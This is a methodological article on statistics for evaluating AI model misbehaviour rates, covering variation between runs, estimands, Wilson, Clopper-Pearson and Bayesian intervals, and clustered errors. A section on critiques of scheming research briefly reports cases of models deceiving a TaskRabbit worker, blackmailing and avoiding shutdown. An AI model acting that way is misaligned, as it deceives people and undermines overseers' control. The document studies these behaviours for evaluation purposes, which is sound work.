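# Statistical inference for experiments on AI model behaviour: from small samples to decisions

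## What an experiment on model behaviour measures

Developers, government institutes and university groups test AI models for unwanted behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, suppressing a message or breaking a rule to finish a task. In a typical test, an evaluator puts a language model into a constructed situation, lets it act, and has a judge (a person or another language model) decide whether the behaviour occurred. The same model can pass such a test on one attempt and fail it on the next. Budgets often limit an experiment to a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, so evaluators need statistical inference to estimate the rate they care about from those attempts and to state how far off the estimate might be.

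That rate is the model's propensity, the probability that it behaves in a given way under stated conditions. A scenario is one test situation or prompt. A run is one execution of the model on one scenario, and the judge scores each run.

Suppose a company has three versions of an office agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. An evaluator writes 20 scenarios that each give the agent a chance to misbehave, and runs each version 10 times in every scenario, for a total of 200 runs per version. Version A misbehaves in 6 runs (3%), 4 of them in one scenario and 2 in another. Version B misbehaves in 1 run (0.5%) and version C in none. The conclusions the company can draw from these observed rates depend on why the runs differed and which rate it wanted to know.

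### Why the outcomes vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so every run on the same prompt should produce the same text.

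In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He's technical post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with the load, can affect the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks. He asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that keep the order of additions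 fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

A changed token matters more in an agent's run than in a short answer, because everything the agent writes and every result its tools return becomes input for the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on 500 software-repair tasks. They tested all 12 combinations of three coding models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures, with ten passes through all the tasks for each combination. Within a single combination, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens and then differed in phrasing. One run went on to search a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Scores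 on single tasks can vary much more than averages. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Whether a model refuses a prompt can also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) on different runs. That variation reflects both temperature changes and chance. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the range was 12% to 24%. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single run at that temperature matched the verdict from many runs about 90% of the time.

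Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove most of this variation, unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest, because the change alters the behaviour under study. Bjarnason and colleagues' data support this advice. One of their models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

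Repeated runs of one scenario reveal nothing about how scenarios differ from each other. Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. With *n* scenarios and *K* runs of each, the variance of the estimated average rate then splits into two parts:

$$\text{variance of the estimate} = \frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}{n}$$

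Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true rates across scenarios, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average run-to-run variance inside a scenario. Adding scenarios shrinks both parts, but adding runs per scenario shrinks only the within-scenario part. In Miller's example, where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, increasing the runs per question from one to two cuts the variance by a third, and increasing them to four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

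The balance between variation within questions and variation between questions differs from test to test, even where the averages agree. *New Report* (2026), a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its own statistical guidance, gives an example of two question sets on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models' results were fairly consistent on any one question but varied a lot between questions. On logic puzzles, the pattern was reversed. Version A in the invented example looks like the word problems, since 18 of its 20 scenarios produced no misbehaviour and one produced it in 4 runs out of 10.

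The wording of a request is another source of variation. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms each: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe answer in at least one other. To check whether chance could explain this, they repeated the original form five times on two of the models, also at temperature 0, and no safe answer became unsafe. Larsen found that labels changed at temperature 0 on 5% to 12% of prompts, but he used different models and a finer set of labels, and he attributed some of the changes to the judge.

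Zhou and colleagues' figure counts a request if any rewording fails, so it describes the worst case over their five forms, and adding more forms can raise it but never lower it. Averages mostly moved less, and no form was the most dangerous for every model. Similarly, in *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how models trade safety against business goals, paraphrasing the goals changed scores by at most 5 points. An average can stay steady while results for individual scenarios change in both directions, but rewording can also change the average substantially. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents that work without close direction, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of its runs in an education scenario. That share was 0% under one rewording of the prompt and 100% under another. The study's rewording pilots were small, so the percentages are imprecise, but a difference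 that large is hard to attribute to chance.

Finally, the model itself changes, because developers retrain models and compress them to make them cheaper to run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares such an optimised copy with the original on the same examples to test whether it has degraded. A result for one version doesn't carry over to the next, and even the ranking of two versions can depend on the settings. On one of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview, a retrained version of Qwen3-32B, scored 34.4% against the original's 23.9% when each ran at its recommended temperature, but 19.2% against 22.3% when both ran at 0. The "stated conditions" in the definition of propensity therefore have to include the version, temperature and scaffold as well as the prompt.

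### Three target quantities

The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact quantity an experiment is meant to estimate. The question "How often does version A misbehave?" could refer to any of three target quantities.

- The rate on these 20 scenarios, averaged over endless repetitions of each.
- The rate on the wider population of scenarios that the 20 stand for.
- The rate in deployment, over the situations that real users create.

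*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guidance that NIST summarised, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the rate on the fixed test, from generalized accuracy, the rate on the population. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. The estimate may well be the same for both, as it is for version A (3%), but the uncertainty differs. The table gives version A's standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repetitions of the experiment. The last column assumes that each scenario's rate stays as observed.

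| Target quantity | Standard error with 10 runs per scenario | Standard error with 1,000 runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on these 20 scenarios | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Rate on the wider population | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Rate in deployment | unknown from these runs | unknown from these runs |

For the fixed scenarios, the only source of random error is chance variation between runs, and more runs reduce it. An estimate for the wider population also depends on which scenarios were drawn. Another 20 might have included none like the two that produced misbehaviour, or five. Running the same 20 scenarios a hundred times as often would barely reduce that uncertainty. The textbook formula for 200 independent runs gives 1.2 points, which is slightly too wide for the fixed scenarios and much too narrow for the population. All of these figures are rough, since every case of misbehaviour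 comes from two scenarios, but the difference between the fixed-scenario and population figures is real and changes conclusions. When NIST analysed 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The weak point is the population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. An evaluator who writes 20 scenarios has not drawn them at random from any population. The calculation usefully shows how much the result would vary with new scenarios of the same kind, but someone still has to argue that this is the right kind. Zhou and colleagues declined to make that argument for their five wordings and limited their claims to those five.

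The rate of misbehaviour in deployment is even harder to estimate, because the mix of situations can differ completely from the mix in the test. Version A misbehaved in 30% of its runs across the two bad scenarios and never in the other 18. If situations like those two make up one in a thousand of the agent's real tasks, and the agent behaves well in the rest, the rate in deployment is 0.03%. If they make up half, it is 15%. The 200 runs are compatible with both rates, and only information about how the agent is used can narrow the range. In a comment to NIST on other draft guidance, researchers at Princeton drew on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance in real use.

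### The critique of research on scheming

The gap between a test and real use is widest when researchers build scenarios to provoke the behaviour they are looking for. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this point among other criticisms of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, which relied on striking anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee and counted the signs. His recordings showed that trainers had been unknowingly prompting them.

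Summerfield and colleagues found the same reliance on anecdote in writing about scheming. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep bots out, but researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also objected that many studies had no hypothesis to test and no adequate control condition, a comparison run that differs only in the factor under study. Some studies in effect compared models with perfect behaviour, which is a poor baseline because randomness alone will produce some lapses. In one well-known experiment, researchers instructed models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did. The design could not rule out the possibility that the models were just following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also criticised the studies for weak theory and for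 describing models as having beliefs and intentions that the experiments had not established.

Propensity is also distinct from capability. An agent may be inclined to avoid shutdown but not know which command would prevent it, or may know the command but use it only when told to. A scenario that puts a model under heavy pressure and leaves it no harmless way to reach its goal can show that the model is able to blackmail someone. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such a scenario reveals little about how often models would do so in less contrived conditions.

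A reply anticipated in the critique, that anecdotes are enough for anyone worried about worst cases, is partly right. One well-documented case establishes that the propensity is above zero under those conditions, and an experiment on insider trading was presented as no more than this kind of existence proof. But a single case can't show how often the behaviour occurs or, without a control, what causes it.

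*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), later work from the same institute, addresses this challenge. The researchers registered their plan in advance, built 11 test environments and independently varied 12 features of them, including a threat to replace the AI and a conflict between its goals and those of humans. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Their first versions of the tests typically produced no misbehaviour, so they reworked the tests until some appeared. This risks what they call circular analysis. If a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall whatever role the threat played, because the researcher selected the version in which the rate happened to be high. To guard against this, they tried out their adjustments on random combinations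 of features and randomly chosen models. The rates in tests tuned this way are no guide to deployment, so Järviniemi and colleagues focus on how the rate changes when a feature changes. *SchemeArena* (2026) also varies the features of its scenarios systematically, and measures what agents do unprompted separately from what they can do with guidance.

### The vocabulary of uncertainty

A confidence interval is one of the two main ways evaluators state the uncertainty of a result. It is a range computed by a procedure designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. If a hundred laboratories each repeated the 200 runs of version A and computed a sound 95% interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The actual share is called coverage, and it can fall well below the stated share when there are few runs or the behaviour is rare.

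The other way starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible the evaluator finds each possible rate before seeing the data. The evaluator then updates the prior with the data to get a new distribution, the posterior. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior, the statistical model and the data. Most people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. To compute a credible interval, someone has to choose a prior and defend it. Järviniemi and colleagues, for instance, began with a prior that favoured no particular answer and reported the mean of the posterior with a 95% interval.

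Many papers that compare versions report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, were true. For versions A and C, it is the probability that two versions with equal propensities would produce a gap at least as wide as six cases to none. It is not the probability that the versions are equal. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Failing to detect a difference in an experiment with low power is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, for 80% power, each agent needs about 9 passes through their benchmark to detect an improvement of 2 points and about 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

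### What the results decide

The company must then decide whether to release a version, hold it back, add safeguards such as a monitor on the agent's actions, or test further. It can err by treating an unsafe model as safe, which is a missed hazard, or by treating a safe model as unsafe, which is a false alarm. It misses a hazard if it releases version C because of its clean record and C then misbehaves in a kind of situation that the 20 scenarios left out. It raises a false alarm if it holds back version A because of two scenarios unlike anything users will encounter.

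The two errors rarely do equal harm. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome should not change the assessment of the evidence for it. Even if scheming could be catastrophic, the wish to act before it is too late does not justify accepting any sign of it as evidence. The possible harm should instead affect the choice of action. A company can estimate version A's rate at 3%, say how uncertain that is, and still hold the agent back because a missed hazard would do much more harm than a delay. If it inflates the 3% instead, later readers can't tell how much of the figure came from the runs.

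## Put an interval around a rate from few runs

Version A misbehaved in 6 of its 200 runs (3%), and several methods can put an interval around that rate. To keep the comparison between them simple, we assume for now that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability $p$ of misbehaviour. This assumption makes the intervals too narrow if they are meant to describe any wider population of scenarios.

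### The normal approximation and how it fails

Score each run 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. A single score has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent scores, which is the observed rate $\hat p$, has variance $p(1-p)/n$. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The evaluator doesn't know $p$ and uses $\hat p$ in its place, which gives the interval

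$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The square root is the standard error. For version A, the interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%. This is the Wald interval, the textbook formula, which Miller and others recommend for tests of language models.

The formula fails for the other two versions. Version C never misbehaved, so $\hat p$ and the standard error are both 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but 200 runs without misbehaviour can't rule it out. The interval also has zero width when $\hat p$ is 100%. Version B misbehaved once, and its interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, although a rate can't be negative. The lower limit falls below zero whenever $\hat p$ is above zero but below $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which with 200 runs means one, two or three cases of misbehaviour. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults when they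 applied the formula to the results of real models on a 20-question test of tool use.

Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't fix the underlying problem. When a sample happens to contain too few cases, $\hat p$ and the standard error computed from it are both too low, so the samples that most underestimate the rate produce the narrowest intervals. If the true rate is 1%, about 13% of experiments with 200 runs will contain no cases and give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The "95%" interval can therefore contain the true rate at most about 87% of the time.

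### Three better intervals

Wilson's interval, published in 1927, keeps the normal distribution but doesn't substitute $\hat p$ for $p$ in the standard error. It contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving this quadratic for $p$ gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

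For version A, the limits are 1.4% and 6.4%. The midpoint is 3.9% because the formula in effect adds $z^2$ (about four) imaginary runs, half of them with misbehaviour. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width or extending below 0% or above 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes a shortcut by the statisticians Agresti and Coull that can be done by hand: adding two runs with misbehaviour and two without, then using the normal approximation. For version A, the shortcut gives 1.3% to 6.6%.

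Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, doesn't use the normal distribution at all. The number of cases in $n$ independent runs follows a binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of every possible count. If the evaluator saw $x$ cases, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more cases would occur with probability 2.5%, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would:

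$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

If no run is a case, the lower limit is 0, and if every run is a case, the upper limit is 1. For version A, the limits are 1.1% and 6.4%. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that exact coverage is impossible because the count has to be a whole number, so an interval whose coverage never falls below 95% has to exceed it at most rates.

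The third interval is Bayesian. Its prior is usually a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. The density of Beta($a,b$) is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and the probability of seeing $x$ cases in $n$ runs is proportional to $p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}$. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution:

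$$p \mid \text{data} \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a + x,\; b + n - x)$$

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this posterior. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible in advance. Version A's posterior is then Beta(7, 195), and its interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, the same as Wilson's to a tenth of a percentage point. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives an interval of 1.3% to 6.1%. The Clopper-Pearson limits also come from Beta distributions. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta($x$, $n-x+1$), and the upper is the 97.5th percentile of Beta($x+1$, $n-x$). The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval, according to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021).

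Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws 200 runs at random from the 200 observed ones, allowing repeats, records the rate, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded rates. The table compares all these intervals for version A and for a hypothetical smaller experiment in which A ran once in each scenario and misbehaved in one.

| 95% interval | 1 case in 20 runs | 6 cases in 200 runs |
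|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 15% | 1.0% to 5.5% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 0.5% to 21.1% | 1.3% to 6.1% |

The upper limit matters most for safety, and the normal approximation and the bootstrap gave the lowest upper limits in both experiments. With 20 runs, an evaluator using either method could rule out a true rate of 20%, which the other four intervals include.

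Wilson's interval is a good default. It is available in standard software, and Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians often recommend it for general use. Clopper-Pearson suits a claim that must not overstate the evidence, such as a published upper limit on the rate of a dangerous behaviour, if the evaluator can accept a wider interval. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) largely agrees, and finds that the Jeffreys interval comes closest to its stated coverage on average. Jeffreys also has an advantage when the evaluator needs only one limit. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out that Wilson's coverage looks worse when each end is checked separately than when misses at both ends are counted together.

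### What simulations show

Nobody knows the true rate in a real experiment, so checking whether intervals contain it requires a simulation, where the researcher sets the rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 data sets in all, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate (its coverage). They repeated the simulation five times with new random numbers, and coverage barely changed.

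With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also missed it too often, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Wilson intervals and credible intervals with a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as stated, even in the smallest data sets.

The simulation design favours the credible interval, though, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. Under that condition, a credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have the right average coverage. They also drew the true rates from narrower distributions, including one centred on about 17%, while keeping the uniform prior. The credible intervals were then too wide in small data sets, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. A more important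 limitation for safety tests is that only about a tenth of the simulated rates were below 10%, so the averages are little guide to how the intervals perform for rare behaviour.

Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, gave extreme rates much more weight in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The simulations used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of either end, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size (a "setting"). The table gives the results for 95% intervals.

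| Interval | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Coverage in the worst setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 94.9% | 96.7% | 81.0% | 21 points |
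| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20 points |

Even with 100 items, intervals from the normal approximation covered the true rate only 91.3% of the time. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, an earlier paper on document search, also found that coverage was too low, averaging 85.1% with 20 observations and falling close to zero at the most extreme rates.

In the worst settings, such as a true rate of 2% with 10 runs, 82% of experiments will contain no cases. The normal approximation then gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage can be at most 18%. The credible interval from a uniform prior misses the true rate in the other 18% of experiments, because even a single case in 10 runs raises its lower limit to 2.3%. The uniform prior also gives half its weight to rates above 50%, which is a strange starting point for a behaviour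 that developers have trained the model to avoid.

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. Most versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. If a data set contains no cases, for example, every resample also contains none, so the interval for the rate has zero width. A smoothed version of the bootstrap held its coverage for graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the samples grew.

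Arawjo's software package, evalstats, also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is a judgement call. Arawjo describes it as only loosely informed by the simulations, which suggested that 15 is about where it is hardest for tests for differences to limit false positives without missing real effects. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues' results show that Wilson's interval still works with 3 or 10 questions, though it is imprecise. One case in 3 runs gives an interval from 6% to 79%, which is nearly useless, but 3 cases in 3 runs give 44% to 100%, which is enough to rule out that the behaviour is rare. An evaluator who can't do more runs should report the wide interval rather than nothing.

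### When the normal approximation is good enough

The textbook formula works well when its assumptions hold. If a model misbehaved in 100 of 200 runs, the normal approximation and Wilson's formula would both give 43.1% to 56.9%. If version A had 60 cases in 2,000 runs, still 3%, the two intervals would be 2.3% to 3.7% and 2.3% to 3.8%. The approximation's accuracy depends on the number of cases of the rarer outcome, and version A has only six. Arawjo's results also support the textbook formula. When he drew small samples from real benchmark results, the normal approximation covered the true rate 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.9% with 100.

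Bowyer and colleagues concede the point about assumptions but still advise against the normal approximation. Wilson and Beta intervals are just as easy to compute, do no worse with large samples and do much better with small ones. An evaluator also can't easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, because that depends on the unknown rate. These reasons seem decisive for a single rate, especially since the normal approximation fails most badly when the behaviour is rare, which is the result a developer hopes for.

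### How to choose a prior

A Beta($a,b$) prior counts about as much as $a+b$ earlier runs, $a$ of them with misbehaviour, because updating on $n$ new runs adds the $x$ cases of misbehaviour to $a$ and the $n-x$ clean runs to $b$. The uniform prior counts as two runs and the Jeffreys prior as one, so neither has much influence after a few dozen real runs.

An evaluator with relevant evidence can use a stronger prior. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) suggests building one from the results of an older version of the model, or from the original model's results when testing a compressed copy. If version A's predecessor misbehaved in 1 of 50 runs, adding those runs to a uniform prior gives Beta(2, 50). The table shows the posterior mean and 95% credible interval for each prior.

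| Prior | 1 case in 20 runs | 6 cases in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.1% (1.2% to 23.8%) | 3.5% (1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 7.1% (0.5% to 21.1%) | 3.2% (1.3% to 6.1%) |
| Predecessor, Beta(2, 50) | 4.2% (0.9% to 9.8%) | 3.2% (1.4% to 5.7%) |

With 20 runs, using the predecessor's results as the prior cuts the estimate by more than half and lowers the upper limit from 24% to 10%. Most of that precision comes from the older model's results, so it is useful only if the two models behave alike. With 200 runs, switching priors moves the estimate by 0.3 percentage points and the upper limit by 0.7.

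A prior can also be too strong. Suppose the predecessor had misbehaved in 20 of 2,000 runs, and the evaluator included all of them in the prior. Version A's estimated rate would then be 1.2%, with an upper limit of 1.7%, although A misbehaved in 3% of its own runs, because the old runs would outnumber the new by ten to one. Hariri and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations of eight models and small random updates to them. Using a few trials of the original models as a prior helped to rank the updated ones correctly when there was little new data. With 16 earlier trials per question, the prior helped at first, but as new trials came in, the rankings became less accurate than with a uniform prior.

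A simple safeguard is to fix the prior before seeing the data, give earlier results less weight than the new runs, and also report the answer under a uniform or Jeffreys prior. If the decision changes with the prior, the data aren't yet strong enough to settle it. Bowyer and colleagues more cautiously use only uniform priors, so that the error bars depend on the test results and not on anyone's expectations of the model.

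### The case for each kind of interval

The main argument for Bayesian intervals is that they come from a posterior, which directly gives the probability a decision-maker usually wants. For example, the company may want to know how likely it is that version A's true rate is above 5%. With the uniform prior, that probability is 12%. A confidence interval can't provide it, because frequentist statistics applies probability only to repetitions of the experiment. Bayesian methods also extend easily to harder problems. Hariri and colleagues use the same approach for graded outcomes such as partial compliance, and Bowyer and colleagues use it for grouped questions, for which they know of no ready-made frequentist interval that works in small samples.

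The drawback is that the results depend on the prior, and such probabilities depend on it more than the interval does. The chance that version A's rate is above 5% is 12% with the uniform prior, 9% with the Jeffreys prior and 6% with the prior built from the predecessor's 50 runs. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the prior that gives 6%.

Frequentist intervals leave less room for that kind of choice. A developer and its critics who both use the Wilson method will get the same interval from the same data. Clopper-Pearson also guarantees at least the nominal coverage at every possible true rate, while a credible interval's coverage can drop at particular rates, as it did to 81% with the uniform prior. Arawjo chose a frequentist framing for evalstats partly because users find priors hard to specify and many readers expect frequentist results. For a single rate,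 he recommends Wilson over Jeffreys only to be consistent with that framing, since the two performed about equally well in his simulations.

Bowyer and colleagues argue for Bayesian methods in general, but they also found that Wilson's interval does as well as theirs in this simple setting. An evaluator who only needs an interval for one rate can therefore use either. The Bayesian approach is worth the trouble of defending a prior when the evaluator needs a probability to make a decision, has relevant earlier evidence, or has data with a structure that the simple formulas don't account for.

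## Allow for runs that share a scenario

The company mostly needs to know version A's misbehaviour rate across the wider population of scenarios. An interval for that rate has to allow for all six cases of misbehaviour coming from just two scenarios.

### Why ten runs of one scenario are worth less than ten scenarios

Suppose a version always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in others. One run of a scenario then reveals everything about it, and nine more runs add nothing. If every scenario had the same rate instead, it wouldn't matter which scenarios the runs came from. Most tests fall between these extremes, and the intraclass correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), measures where. It is the correlation between the scores of two runs of the same scenario, or equivalently the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

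$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

Let $m$ be the number of runs per scenario and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single score. The variance of the sum of $m$ scores from one scenario consists of $m$ variances, each $\sigma^2$, and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

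The first factor is the variance for $m$ independent runs. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a standard tool of survey sampling usually credited to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. If $\rho$ is 0.25, ten runs of one scenario have a design effect of 3.25, so they are worth about three runs in separate scenarios. Each further run adds less, and no number of runs of that scenario would be worth more than $1/\rho$, or four, runs in separate scenarios.

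### The clustered standard error

An evaluator doesn't need to know $\rho$ to get a valid standard error. Miller recommended that evaluators of language models use clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, when questions come in related groups. The same formula works for runs grouped by scenario:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(s_{ic} - \bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

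Here $N$ is the total number of runs, $s_{ic}$ is the score of run $i$ in scenario $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations from $\bar s$ within each scenario before squaring them. Positive and negative deviations tend to cancel if runs are independent, but if runs in the same scenario have similar scores, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows.

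Version A's average is 0.03. In its worst scenario, with four cases in ten runs, the deviations sum to $4 - 10 \times 0.03 = 3.7$. In the scenario with two cases they sum to 1.7, and in each of the 18 scenarios with no cases they sum to −0.3. The squares of these 20 sums add up to 18.2. Taking the square root and then dividing by 200 gives 2.1 percentage points.

When every scenario has the same number of runs, the evaluator can use a simpler method that is slightly better with few scenarios. It treats the 20 scenario averages as the data and divides their standard deviation, 9.8 points, by $\sqrt{20}$. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is slightly larger because the standard deviation divides by 19 instead of 20. The formula for independent runs gives 1.2 points. The ratio of the two variances is 3.3, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.25 and means that version A's 200 runs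 give about as much precision as 61 independent runs.

Miller found similar gaps in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.46, so an evaluator can't guess the size of the correction from the test's format.

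The clustered formula also can't detect clustering from a single case of misbehaviour, because one case can't show whether cases tend to occur in the same scenario. Version B misbehaved once, so the two formulas' agreement on a standard error of 0.5 points doesn't mean that its runs are independent.

For version A, the usual 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from −1.3% to 7.3%. The standard error is now sensible, but the interval is still symmetric, so it falls below zero, as the normal approximation did for version B. A quick fix is to use the effective number of runs in Wilson's formula. With a rate of 3% and 61 effective runs, this gives 0.8% to 10.8%. However, it treats the design effect as known, even though its estimate depends on two scenarios.

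### A hierarchical model for version A

A hierarchical model accounts for that extra uncertainty by giving each scenario its own rate and assuming that those rates come from a common distribution. The beta-binomial model is the simplest such model for yes-or-no outcomes, and an evaluator can fit it to version A's results in four steps.

Each scenario $i$ has a rate $\theta_i$, drawn from a Beta($a,b$) distribution. The target quantity is the rate in the wider population, which is the mean of that distribution, $\mu = a/(a+b)$. The spread between scenarios determines the intraclass correlation, $\rho = 1/(a+b+1)$.

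The second step is to work out how probable each count is. Given its rate, a scenario's $m$ runs are independent and the number of cases is binomial. Since nobody observes $\theta_i$, the model averages over all its possible values, which gives the probability of $y$ cases:

$$P(y) = \binom{m}{y}\frac{B(a+y,\; b+m-y)}{B(a,b)}$$

$B$ is the beta function, which standard software provides.

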